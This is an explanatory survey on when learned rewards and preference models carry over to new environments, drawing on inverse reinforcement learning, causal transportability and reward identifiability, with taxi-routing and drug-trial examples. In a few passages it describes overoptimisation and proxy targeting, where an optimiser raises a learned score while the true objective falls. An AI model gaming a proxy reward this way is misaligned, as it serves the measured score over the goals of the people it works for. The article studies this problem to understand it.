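# When a Learned Objective Can Be Trusted in Environments Unlike Those It Was Learned In

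## What a learned objective is, and what it means for one to carry over

A learned objective is a reward function, preference model or goal that a machine acquires from data rather than one a programmer writes by hand. The data usually record what people do, or which of two things they prefer. Engineers use such data because people can often perform a task well, or judge a performance well, without being able to say what makes it good. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early success in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recordings of the pilot, and used them to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Similarly, developers of large language models train a reward model, which scores outputs, on people's choices between pairs of answers.

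The source is the setting in which a machine learns an objective, and the target is the setting in which someone uses it. The two often differ. For example, a self-driving car may move to a city with different roads, or a chatbot may serve people unlike those who judged its answers. Whether the objective still identifies good behaviour in the target depends on assumptions that the source data alone cannot confirm. Three bodies of research bear on those assumptions. Theorists of inverse reinforcement learning study how much one can infer about a reward from behaviour. Machine-learning researchers test reward models on unfamiliar inputs and under heavy optimisation. Researchers in causal inference, epidemiology and economics study when a finding from one population holds in another, under the names transportability and external validity.

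### A driver's preferences in two cities

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. They used the traces to infer what the drivers cared about in a route. Suppose a firm now wants a car in a second city to choose routes by those preferences.

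The usual framework for such a problem is the Markov decision process. A state is a situation the driver can be in. Ziebart and colleagues treated each of some 300,000 road segments as a state. An action is a choice the driver can make in a state, such as a turn at an intersection. The dynamics, or transition law, give the probability P(s'|s,a) of each next state s' after action a in state s. A reward function r assigns a number to states or to state-action pairs. Ziebart and colleagues built theirs as a weighted sum of 22 counts, including the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. A policy is a rule giving the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its value is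 the expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], and an optimal policy has the highest value available.

For example, suppose a driver at a junction can reach the station by the main road or by side streets. The main road takes 6 minutes when clear and 16 when jammed. In the source city it jams on one trip in ten, so the expected time is 7 minutes. The side streets always take 9 minutes and include one hard turn. The driver loses one unit of reward per minute and one per hard turn, and the trip is short enough to ignore discounting. The main road is then worth −7 and the side streets −10, so the optimal policy is to take the main road.

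### Learning from behaviour and from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the driver's choices, which requires a model of how the driver chooses. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed an optimal demonstrator, so the reward must be one under which no other policy would have done better. This is a weak constraint. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it, because every policy is then optimal. At the junction, the choice of the main road implies only that 9 minutes plus the cost of a hard turn exceeds 7. Any cost above −2 fits, so the driver could mildly like hard turns or strongly dislike them.

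Ziebart and colleagues assumed a noisily optimal driver, who usually takes the better route but sometimes lapses, less often when the routes differ more in reward. In their model, the probability of a path grows exponentially with its reward, and paths of equal reward are equally likely. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called a later version of this approach the most popular formulation of the problem. At the junction, an exponential rule gives the main road a probability of e⁻⁷/(e⁻⁷ + e⁻¹⁰), or about 95%. If a hard turn had a reward of −4, the driver would take the side streets about once in 400 trips instead of once in 20. So if the learner knows the reward for a minute of travel, it can infer the reward for a turn from how often the driver lapses.

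It does so only if the learner also knows how noisy the driver is. Researchers express the noise as a temperature that divides the rewards before the exponential. At temperature 1, a 95% share for the main road means the two routes' rewards differ by 3. A learner who wrongly assumes temperature 2 infers a difference of 6 from the same share and concludes that a hard turn lowers the reward by 4. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) assume the temperature is known in the main analysis of *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When the assumed temperature is wrong, their guarantees for new environments include an extra error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of the assumed optimum.

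The second way of learning an objective skips the demonstration and asks people to compare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the standard model, which bears the names of Bradley and Terry:

P(y preferred to y') = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y')), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here y and y' are two responses to the same prompt, or two rides over the same route. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. The formula is the same as the noisy driver's rule for two options, and the 95% at the junction is sigmoid(3). Both methods therefore make the same assumption about how people's mistakes vary with the stakes.

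Only differences in reward enter the formula. If a smooth ride scores 2 and a jerky one 1, passengers should prefer the smooth ride with probability sigmoid(1), about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. A gap of 2 would give 88%, so the size of the gap affects the comparisons, but adding the same amount to both scores does not. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the amount added can even vary with the prompt. A model that adds ten points to every ride to the airport, and none to rides to school, fits the comparisons as well as one that adds nothing. This is harmless while the car is only choosing how to make a given trip, but a car that also chose which trips to make would rank them partly by an arbitrary constant.

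### Why a reward should travel better than a policy

A firm that only wanted to reproduce the taxi drivers' behaviour could copy their policy without learning a reward, a method called behavioural cloning. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) introduced inverse reinforcement learning. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell already held that a reward transfers better than a policy, because a slight change in the dynamics can make a policy unusable, with no straightforward way to revise it, but leaves the reward unchanged. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

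In the second city the main road jams on six trips in ten, so its expected time rises to 12 minutes. At the junction, a car with the copied policy still takes the main road and loses an average of 12 units, compared with 10 on the side streets. The rule "take the main road" depended on both the driver's dislike of delay and the source city's rate of jams, and only the dislike of delay still holds. A car with the true reward and the new jam rate works out that the side streets are better.

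Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, ran a comparison of this kind in simulation. They trained a policy to imitate drivers in Boston and used it unchanged in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It reached its goal in 42% of scenarios. They then trained it further on Singapore's map, with a reward of 1 for arriving, penalties of 0.75 for colliding and for leaving the road, and a term that kept it close to the Boston policy. Success rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on the version, and the cars moved more like those of Singapore's drivers, even though the training used no data from them. Further training with the same reward on Boston's roads helped much less, so the gain came largely from optimising on Singapore's map. In a Boston scenario, a car with a policy trained to imitate Singapore's drivers kept left and hit an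 oncoming car head-on within four seconds.

Wang and colleagues wrote their reward by hand, though, so their result shows that a suitable objective can carry over to new environments, not that learning will produce one. Road tests of learned rewards have so far provided little evidence on that second point. For example, in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) learned a reward from more than 500 hours of driving in Las Vegas and used it to steer a real car through heavy traffic in the same city, on the Las Vegas Strip.

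The most direct test is less encouraging, because a learned reward beat a cloned policy only when the demonstrations came from several different dynamics. Villin and colleagues generated artificial environments with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each method 100 demonstrations, and measured its worst loss across 1,000 new sets of dynamics. When the demonstrations came from one set of dynamics, the worst loss was 0.18 for the learned reward and 0.15 for the cloned policy. With a more irregular collection of training environments, the losses were 0.24 and 0.20. When the demonstrations came from several dynamics, the best method cut the loss to 0.03 in the first collection and 0.13 in the more irregular one.

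The junction shows how this can happen. Take the learner who misjudged the noise and concluded that a hard turn costs 4.

| Cost of a hard turn | City | Main road | Side streets | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true reward) | Source | −7 | −10 | Main road |
| 1 (true reward) | Target | −12 | −10 | Side streets |
| 4 (learned reward) | Source | −7 | −13 | Main road |
| 4 (learned reward) | Target | −12 | −13 | Main road |

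In the source city, the true and learned rewards lead to the same route, so nobody watching the car there would notice a fault. In the target, optimising the learned reward gives the same bad route as copying the policy. The old argument holds for the true reward, but it holds for a learned reward only as far as the errors in learning do not affect decisions in the target. Behaviour in a single environment is generally not enough to rule out errors that do.

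### Success as low regret

Arora and Doshi explain why it makes sense to measure such errors by lost value. The numerical distance between two reward functions is misleading because doubling a reward function changes nearly every number in it without changing any decision. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is also misleading, because one wrong choice at a crucial point can ruin a whole journey. Regret avoids both problems. It is the value of the best policy in the target minus the value of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, with both values computed under the true reward. In the table's target city, regret is 12 − 10 = 2.

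Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could serve to train another car elsewhere, and turn regret into a criterion. Let r* be the demonstrator's true reward and r̂ the learned one. Then r̂ is ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if, for every law P in the set,

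SubOpt_P(r*, RL_P(r̂)) ≤ ε.

RL_P(r̂) is the behaviour that is optimal for the learned reward under P, and SubOpt_P(r*, ·) is the amount of true reward that this behaviour gives up. When ε is zero, the reward is exactly transferable, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour regard as unrealistic with a finite number of demonstrations. Their definition of value also includes a regulariser, a term that favours spreading probability over several actions, but the numbers for the junction are calculated without it.

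A reward is thus transferable only to a particular set of environments, within a particular tolerance. Suppose the main road's jam rate can take any value from 0 to 100%. The side streets become the better choice once the rate passes 40%, but a car with the learned reward switches to them only above 70%. The error makes no difference below 40% or above 70%, but between those rates the car does up to 3 units worse per trip. The learned reward is therefore 3-transferable to the full range of cities and exactly transferable to those with few jams. A city very unlike the source can be safer than one that differs moderately, and a successful trial in one new place is little evidence of success in the next.

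Computing regret requires the true reward, which the firm lacks. The definition is therefore useful in proofs and simulations, but practical checks need a substitute. The definition also lets only the transition law vary. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) lets the discount factor and the regulariser change as well, and proves bounds on the regret. In its example, drivers demonstrate on a closed test track and the policy is meant for city streets. The paper still assumes that one reward function is right in both places.

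### Four kinds of change

The second city may differ from Pittsburgh in more than its roads, and an assumption that justifies carrying an objective over under one kind of change may not justify it under another. When only the dynamics change, such as the jam rate or the side of the road traffic drives on, the driver's preferences are still the right objective. Whether we can learn them well enough to carry over depends on whether the driver's behaviour in Pittsburgh was enough to separate those preferences from the effects of Pittsburgh's roads.

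The situations a car meets can change even when the rules of the road stay the same. If the Pittsburgh data contain no snow, the learned reward for driving in snow is an extrapolation, even if the car predicts its own skidding well. One of the conditions Hao and colleagues use for their preferred estimator is coverage, which means that the state-action pairs the best target policy visits must occur often enough in the source data. Statisticians call this kind of requirement positivity. It cannot hold literally for language models, because any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead ask that every combination of the underlying features that matter to people have some chance of occurring.

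A change in whose preferences count is more fundamental, because it replaces the true reward itself. Passengers in the second city may want a slower and calmer ride than a Pittsburgh taxi driver would choose, in which case regret must be computed with the passengers' reward. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map does not capture local driving culture.

The strength of optimisation can change while everything else stays fixed. A learned reward may rank the routes people drive quite well and still give far too high a score to manoeuvres no person has tried, and a stronger optimiser is more likely to find them. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy from scratch on their simple reward, with nothing tying it to human driving, it achieved near-perfect success but moved less like a human driver than the policy they had kept close to human driving. If such optimisation goes far enough, the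 true objective falls while the learned score keeps rising, which is known as overoptimisation.

Statisticians make a distinction that applies across all four. Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the relation between a case and its outcome stays the same. For example, there may be more trips at night, while passengers judge any given night ride as they did before. In the other kind of change, that relation itself changes, so passengers judge the same ride differently. The distinction also explains the appeal of learning rewards rather than policies. When traffic jams become more common, the best action in a given situation changes even though the worth of each outcome stays the same.

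The kind of change a learner faces can depend on what the data record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who tend to like detailed answers full of jargon, and lay users, who do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts choose the detailed answer 80% of the time and lay users 30%. In a source population that is 70% expert, the detailed answer wins 65% of comparisons. In a target population that is 20% expert, it wins 40%, so the majority preference flips. If the data record who is an expert, this is only covariate shift, because the 80% and the 30% still hold and anyone who knows the new mix can recompute the average. If the data do not record who is an expert, the relation between answer and preference appears to have changed, and more comparisons from the source population would only estimate the 65% more precisely.

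## Which differences between settings permit transfer: selection diagrams and transport formulas

Recomputing the average preference for a new mix of experts and lay users assumes that an expert in the target prefers what an expert in the source would have preferred. Researchers seldom state such assumptions. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) observed in *External Validity* that the literature on generalising from studies consists mostly of "threats", which are explanations of what may go wrong when a result moves between populations. It rarely gives "licensing assumptions", which are conditions under which the move is valid. Researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because listing threats looks prudent, whereas stating an assumption invites criticism, especially if it is precise enough for readers to imagine easily how it could fail. Stating an assumption exactly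 also requires a formal language for how two populations differ, while a threat can be described in plain English.

### Causal graphs and selection nodes

Pearl and Bareinboim built that language on causal graphs. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. Every node has a mechanism, an equation that sets its value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the graph. Leaving out an arrow from language skill to recovery, for example, is a claim that improving a patient's language skill, with everything else held fixed, would not change the recovery.

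The do-operator distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. P(y|x) is the probability of outcome y among people who took treatment x. P(y|do(x)) is its probability if everyone received x. To compute P(y|do(x)), one deletes the equation that normally determines who takes the treatment, sets X to x and leaves the other equations alone. The two quantities differ if, for example, older people seek treatment more often and also recover less often. A randomised trial measures P(y|do(x)) directly because it assigns treatment by chance rather than by patients' choices.

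A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra nodes, labelled S, for the differences between source and target. The analyst draws an arrow from an S node to a variable whenever that variable's mechanism, or the background factors feeding it, might differ between the two populations. Including an S node only allows for a difference, but leaving one out is a substantive assumption that both populations share the variable's mechanism. Transfer depends on these assumptions, so an analyst who puts an S node on every variable can transfer nothing.

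### From Los Angeles to New York

Pearl and Bareinboim explain the method with three versions of one problem. A trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y. Nobody can run a trial in New York, where only observational data exist. An asterisk marks New York's probabilities.

In the first version, the trial reports the effect in each age group z, and New Yorkers are older. The diagram has a selection node on age and none on the outcome. The derivation takes three steps:

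P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P\*(y|do(x), z) P\*(z|do(x))
= Σ_z P\*(y|do(x), z) P\*(z)
= Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P\*(z).

The first line splits the population by age, which is always legitimate. The second holds because a treatment does not change anyone's age. The third replaces New York's age-specific results with those from Los Angeles, which is justified only because no selection node points to the outcome. The last line is a transport formula, which combines experimental results from the source with observations from the target.

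In an example with invented numbers, the treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in the young and 5 in the old. In Los Angeles, where 80% of people are young, the average effect is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points. In New York, where 40% are young, it is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11 points.

In the second version, nobody has measured age. The trial instead records language skill, which has no effect on treatment or recovery but is related to age. Say that in Los Angeles 90% of the young and 40% of the old are fluent in English, so that 80% of everyone is. The average effect is 18.5 points among the fluent, who are mostly young, and 11 among the rest. In New York only 60% of people are fluent. The first formula, with fluency in place of age, gives 0.6 × 18.5 + 0.4 × 11 = 15.5 points for New York, but whether that is right depends on why fluency differs between the cities.

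| Role of fluency | What differs in New York | Effect in New York |
|---|---|---|
| It changes how people respond to treatment | Fewer people are fluent | 15.5 |
| It is only a sign of age | How people become fluent; ages are the same | 17 |
| It is only a sign of age | Ages; fluency depends on age as before | 11 |

In the middle row the selection node is on fluency, and no directed path leads from there to recovery, so the formula is P\*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x)) and the 17 points carry over unadjusted. In the last row the node is on age. To lower the fluent share to 60%, the young must make up 40% of the city, and the effect is 11 points, as before. Reweighting by fluency fails here because fluent New Yorkers are older than fluent Angelenos, so the effect among them is 14 points instead of 18.5. The trial results and fluency figures are identical in all three rows, so a larger trial would not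 help to choose between them. That requires knowing how the difference between the cities arose.

In the third version, Z is a biological marker on the path from treatment to outcome. Suppose a drug protects against heart disease partly by lowering cholesterol and partly in other ways. Among people on the drug, 95% of those with low cholesterol and 85% of those with high cholesterol stay healthy. Without the drug the figures are 90% and 80%. In Los Angeles, 80% of people on the drug and 20% of the others have low cholesterol, so the drug raises the healthy share from 82% to 93%, or by 11 points. New Yorkers' cholesterol responds differently, so the selection node is on cholesterol. The derivation starts from the same first line as before, but the drug does change cholesterol, so P\*(z|do(x)) does not reduce to P\*(z). If no hidden factor affects both who takes the drug and their cholesterol,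 it equals P\*(z|x), which anyone can observe in New York. The formula is then

P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P\*(z|x).

If 90% of New Yorkers on the drug and 70% of those not on it have low cholesterol, then 94% of the first group and 87% of the second are healthy, so the drug raises the share of healthy people by 7 percentage points.

### When no formula exists

More complicated diagrams require a general procedure based on the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting causal expressions. The first adds or removes an observation, the second exchanges an action for an observation, and the third adds or removes an action. Each rule applies only when certain variables are independent in a version of the graph with some arrows removed. Pearl and Bareinboim's theorem states that an effect is transportable if these rules can turn P(y|do(x), s) into an expression in which s appears only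 in terms without a do. Terms without s describe mechanisms that both populations share, so the source trial can supply them. The terms that contain s have no do, so they require only observation of the target population.

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) proves the converse for causal effects and gives an algorithm that finds a formula whenever one exists. When the algorithm fails, it returns an s-hedge, a pattern in the graph that appears if and only if transfer is impossible. A failure therefore means that no derivation from the current assumptions can work, and the analyst must add knowledge, such as a further measurement or a claim that an effect is linear.

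To prove that no formula exists, one must construct two models that fit the same selection diagram and agree on the source observations, every source experiment and the target observations, but disagree on the effect in the target. The simplest case has a treatment X, an outcome Y, a hidden common cause U and a selection node on Y. Suppose U is a fair coin and people always choose X = U unless someone intervenes. In the source, both models set Y to 1 exactly when X and U differ. In the target, the first model reverses that rule, and the second always sets Y to 1. Without intervention, X equals U, so Y is always 1 in the target under both models. If someone forces X to 1, the probability that Y = 1 in the target is ½ under the first model and 1 under the second, and the available data cannot determine which is correct.

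A valid formula can also fail because the source data lack the cases it needs. The first formula multiplies each age group's share of New York's population by that group's result in Los Angeles, so it can't be computed if the trial enrolled nobody over 80. This violates positivity, the requirement that the source data cover the cases that matter in the target. Suppose a tenth of New Yorkers belong to an age group missing from the trial. An effect on a recovery rate can be anywhere between −100 and 100 percentage points, so without further assumptions, the missing group could raise or lower the city's average effect by up to 10 points. This problem isn't visible in a selection diagram, which shows which mechanisms the settings share but not which cases the data include.

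### A diagram for a learned reward

What follows applies Pearl and Bareinboim's rules for treatments to rewards by analogy, since they did not prove them for rewards. In a situation such as a junction or a prompt, an action leads to an outcome through the dynamics. A judge assigns the outcome a value that depends on the judge's traits, and a feedback process turns that value into a record, such as a choice between two rides. The learner uses these records to estimate the mechanism that maps an outcome and a judge's traits to a value. Any of these steps might differ in the target setting.

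| Selection node on | Example | What carries over | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Jams become more common | The reward for each outcome | The value of an action |
| Situations | More trips at night | The reward in each kind of situation | The reward model's average accuracy |
| Judges' traits | Fewer experts, more lay users | Preferences within each recorded group | The average preference |
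| Valuation itself | Lay users in the two cities want different things | The dynamics, if shared | The reward |
| Feedback process | Raters have less time | The reward, if correctly inferred | The match between stated and real preferences |

The first row is the taxi problem. The rewards for a clear run and a jammed one stay the same, and substituting the target's jam rate lowers the main road's value from −7 to 0.4 × (−6) + 0.6 × (−16) = −12. This calculation has the same form as the cholesterol formula, with travel time as the marker on the path from action to value. It works only if the learned reward applies to outcomes, because a score of −7 learned for "the main road" already combines drivers' preferences with the source city's traffic.

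A selection node on the feedback process doesn't make a correct reward wrong, but it can make it look wrong. If two rides differ in reward by 3, and hurried passengers in the second city answer at temperature 2 instead of 1, the share who choose the better ride falls from 95% to 82%, although nobody's preferences have changed. A firm that checked its reward model against the new answers could mistake the added noise for a difference in preferences.

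A stronger optimiser changes how actions are chosen, which would put a selection node on the action. Pearl and Bareinboim prove that an analyst estimating a treatment's effect can ignore such a node, because the do-operator deletes the mechanism that chose the treatment. By the same reasoning, stronger optimisation of a fixed reward does not change the value of any given action. It does damage by violating positivity, because the optimiser picks actions that the source data never covered.

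### Acting directly on a proxy

The cholesterol example also shows what happens when people start to target a measurement. A surrogate endpoint is a marker that doctors use in place of an outcome that is slow or expensive to measure. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that once a trial has shown cholesterol to be a good surrogate, manufacturers will rush to sell substances that lower it.

Suppose one such substance has no other action and raises the share of people with low cholesterol from 20% to 80%, as the drug did, so the two are equal when judged by cholesterol. The healthy share rises from 82% to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88%, a gain of 6 points, compared with 11 for the drug. The drug's other 5 points came from its direct action, which the new substance lacks. The substance's gain would be smaller still if something else, such as a good diet, both lowered cholesterol and protected the heart.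 Part of the difference in health between people with low and high cholesterol would then be due to diet, and a substance that acts on cholesterol alone would not produce that part.

Setting a variable directly removes the arrows that lead into it in the graph, so its value no longer carries information about its usual causes. A learned reward can have the same problem. Its scores may track the true reward in the source because both respond to the same qualities in an answer or a ride. If an optimiser finds a way to raise the score without improving those qualities, the source data don't show what happens to the true reward.

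### From estimating effects to choosing actions

Identifying the best action can require less information than finding the exact value of every action. In *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, Park and Lee (2025) study an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions, learns only the reward of the one it chose, and has data from other environments. In their opening example, a hidden factor such as physical activity is more common in Boston than in Houston, and the treatment choice that does better in Houston does worse in Boston.

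When the diagram allows a transport formula, their algorithm computes an action's expected reward from the source data. When it does not, the algorithm can sometimes still compute bounds. In one simulation, the source data show that one action has an expected reward of at least 0.83 and that two others have at most 0.80, so the agent discards those two without trying them. Across three simulations of 50,000 rounds, the algorithm's total regret was 37%, 39% and 55% of the regret of a similar algorithm without source data. The agent already knew the causal diagram and where the environments might differ, so these results show how much source data can help once that knowledge has been obtained.

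*Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability* (Deng, Kyrki and Baumann, 2025) treats a case similar to that of the fluent New Yorkers. Its example is a car that must choose among driving policies suited to different weather but observes only camera images, which are a proxy for the weather. The source data record the weather as well. If the target has a different climate, a policy's reward in given weather carries over, but its reward given an image does not, because the probability of each kind of weather given that image has changed. In the paper's simulations, agents that carried over the rewards for each value of the proxy had regret that grew in proportion to time, and they eventually did worse than agents that started with no source data.

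When the context and its proxy each take two values, Deng and colleagues show how to recover the hidden distribution. With the New York figures, the share of young people is

(0.60 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 40%,

where 0.60 is the fluent share in New York, and 0.90 and 0.40 are the fluent shares among young and old Angelenos. This requires source data that record age. It also requires fluency to depend on age in the same way in both cities, which rules out the middle row of the table by assumption.

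Work on learned rewards has only begun to use these tools. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, by Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), extends inverse reinforcement learning to environments described by a causal diagram, but covers transportability only in its closing discussion of further tasks.

### Must a robust agent know the causes?

The theorems so far show that causal knowledge is enough for transfer when the diagram permits it, but not whether it is necessary. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that keeps its regret low under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A neural network therefore cannot keep its regret low under all those shifts solely by exploiting regularities that no causal diagram expresses.

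The proof infers what an agent knows from the points at which its decisions change. At the taxi junction, the side streets become the better choice once the main road jams on more than 40% of trips. Suppose an observer blocks the main road on a chosen fraction of trips and tells the car that fraction. If the car switches to the side streets when the fraction reaches one third, the observer can infer that its policy reflects a natural jam rate of 10%, because ⅓ + ⅔ × 0.1 = 0.4. Richens and Everitt apply the same kind of query to every variable that influences the agent's utility. For almost all decision tasks of the type they consider, an optimal agent's choices determine the whole causal graph over those variables and all its probabilities. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate and can miss weak causal links, with errors that grow in proportion to regret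 when regret is small.

The result requires the agent to cope with every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment, which is far more than any test could cover. The proof also excludes tasks in which the agent's action affects the reward by changing the environment, as in a Markov decision process, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.

For learned objectives, the theorem's most important condition is that the utility function is known and never changes. The observer at the junction could deduce the jam rate only by knowing what the car gains and loses on each route. The theorem is therefore about what an agent knows about the world, not whether it has the right goal. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. An agent with such a model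 but a faulty learned reward could competently pursue the wrong goal in every city. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a later paper, adds that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge of the environment than adapting to new tasks within the same environment.

### The extrapolator's circle

These methods depend on knowing where the selection nodes belong, and philosophers of science doubt that anyone can know this without already knowing the effect in the new setting. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) discusses this objection, raised by LaFollette and Shanks and by Steel, who called it the extrapolator's circle. Suppose X causes Y in one population by way of Z. To justify the same conclusion in a second population, a researcher checks that X affects Z there and that Z affects Y. But these checks already establish that X affects Y in the second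 population, so the first study adds nothing. Similarly, if a firm collected thousands of comparisons in the second city to confirm that passengers there share the taxi drivers' preferences, it could train its reward model on those comparisons.

Khosrowi argues that reweighting does not escape the circle. It corrects for differences in how common a characteristic is, but not for differences in how strongly the characteristic matters or whether it matters at all. Extra tuition might increase the benefit of schooling in one country by helping pupils revise, and reduce it in another where classmates stigmatise those who need help. Adjusting for the amount of tuition would then move the estimate in the wrong direction. An experiment in the second country that revealed this problem would also reveal the effect of schooling there.

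The purely logical version of the objection fails in Pearl and Bareinboim's examples. In the first New York problem, hidden factors affect both who takes the treatment and who recovers, so no amount of observation in New York alone would reveal the treatment's effect there. The researcher can calculate it from New York's age distribution and the Los Angeles trial, assuming that age-specific effects are the same in both cities. The trial is not redundant, because this takes less information about New York than finding the effect there directly would. The weak point is the assumption, because the age distribution is no evidence for it.

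Steel's own reply was a method called comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the mechanism in the source, then compares the two populations only at late stages through which any effect must pass. Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin that causes cancer in several animal species, to varying degrees depending on their metabolism. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, so the human data alone could not show whether the toxin was responsible. Khosrowi accepts that such comparisons can help to explain an effect that has already occurred. Predicting the effect of something nobody has yet tried is harder, because the mechanism has not yet run in the target and so has left no traces to compare. Khosrowi suggests that economists may need qualitative evidence in such cases. Using a learned objective in a new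 city for the first time usually requires this kind of prediction.

Transfer is somewhat easier when the aim is low regret rather than an exact estimate. Checking an assumption can take much less data than learning a reward from scratch. If experts in the source chose the detailed answer 80% of the time, a hundred comparisons by experts in the target would measure their rate to within about 8 points, enough to expose a large difference on that one question. A decision may also require little information about the reward. In the city where the main road jams on six trips in ten, the best route depends only on whether passengers mind a hard turn less than they mind three minutes of delay. Where it jams on five trips in ten, the threshold is two minutes, and the firm has to know its passengers' preferences better.

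## What behaviour in one environment leaves undetermined about the reward

Suppose the firm has unlimited recordings of drivers in the source city, and also knows the jam rate, the drivers' discount factor and how noisy their choices are. It still cannot work out the separate rewards for a clear run and a jam on the main road, which it needs to value that road in the target city. The true rewards are −6 for a clear run and −16 for a jam, but the drivers' choices depend only on the average, which is −7 when one trip in ten is jammed. A reward of −7 for both outcomes fits those choices equally well, and so does −8 for a clear run and +2 for a jam, as if drivers enjoyed jams. In the target city, where six trips in ten are jammed, the main road is really worth −12, but these alternatives value it at −7 and −2. A car using either one would wrongly choose the main road over the side streets, which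 are worth −10.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) identify exactly which rewards a learner cannot distinguish by observing behaviour in one environment. They assume the learner knows the demonstrator's entire policy, so more data would not help. They let the reward r(s,a,s') depend on the state, the action and the next state, because a reward averaged over next states would be correct for only one set of dynamics.

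### Two ways to change a reward without changing behaviour

Potential shaping gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and turns a reward r₁ into

r₂(s,a,s') = r₁(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The agent gains γΦ(s') when it enters a state and loses Φ(s') when it leaves one step later. Discounting shrinks the later loss by a factor of γ, so the two cancel. For example, let γ be 0.9 and give a bridge a potential of 100. A car gains 90 on reaching the bridge and loses 100 on the next step, which is worth 90 at the time of arrival. Over a whole journey, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state:

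Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀).

Potential shaping changes the return from each starting state by a fixed amount that the agent's actions cannot alter. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

Successor redistribution moves reward among an action's possible next states. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, introduced it under the name S'-redistribution. Two rewards differ by successor redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

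Σ P(s'|s,a) r₁(s,a,s') = Σ P(s'|s,a) r₂(s,a,s'),

where both sums run over the next states s'. The three pairs of rewards for the main road are an example. The definition also allows any reward at all for an outcome that never occurs. If the main road never floods in the source city, the learned reward for a flood could be a million. Unlike potential shaping, successor redistribution works at any discount factor but only under the dynamics P that appear in the formula.

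### What each model of the demonstrator determines

An optimal demonstrator takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q\*(s,a)/T), where T is the temperature and Q\*(s,a) is the expected reward of the action plus the discounted value of behaving optimally afterwards. A maximum causal entropy demonstrator maximises reward plus α times the entropy, or randomness, of its choices, and it takes its own later randomness into account. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes, where a missed connection would add more time than the route saves. A traveller prone to mistakes may prefer the direct train, even though a perfect planner would choose the faster route.

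| Model of the demonstrator | Rewards that fit the same behaviour differ by | What the learner gets right in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and successor redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximum causal entropy | Potential shaping and successor redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | The optimal policies |

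If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, the ratio of two actions' probabilities in a state is exp((Q\*(s,a) − Q\*(s,b))/T), so a learner who knows T can recover the difference in value between any two actions in that state. It can't recover the overall level of value in each state, which potential shaping changes, or how an action's expected reward is divided among next states, which successor redistribution changes. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the size that Villin and colleagues used, the reward consists of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 numbers. Potential shaping can vary it in 20 independent ways and successor redistribution in 1,900, so the demonstrator's policy determines only the remaining 80 degrees of freedom.

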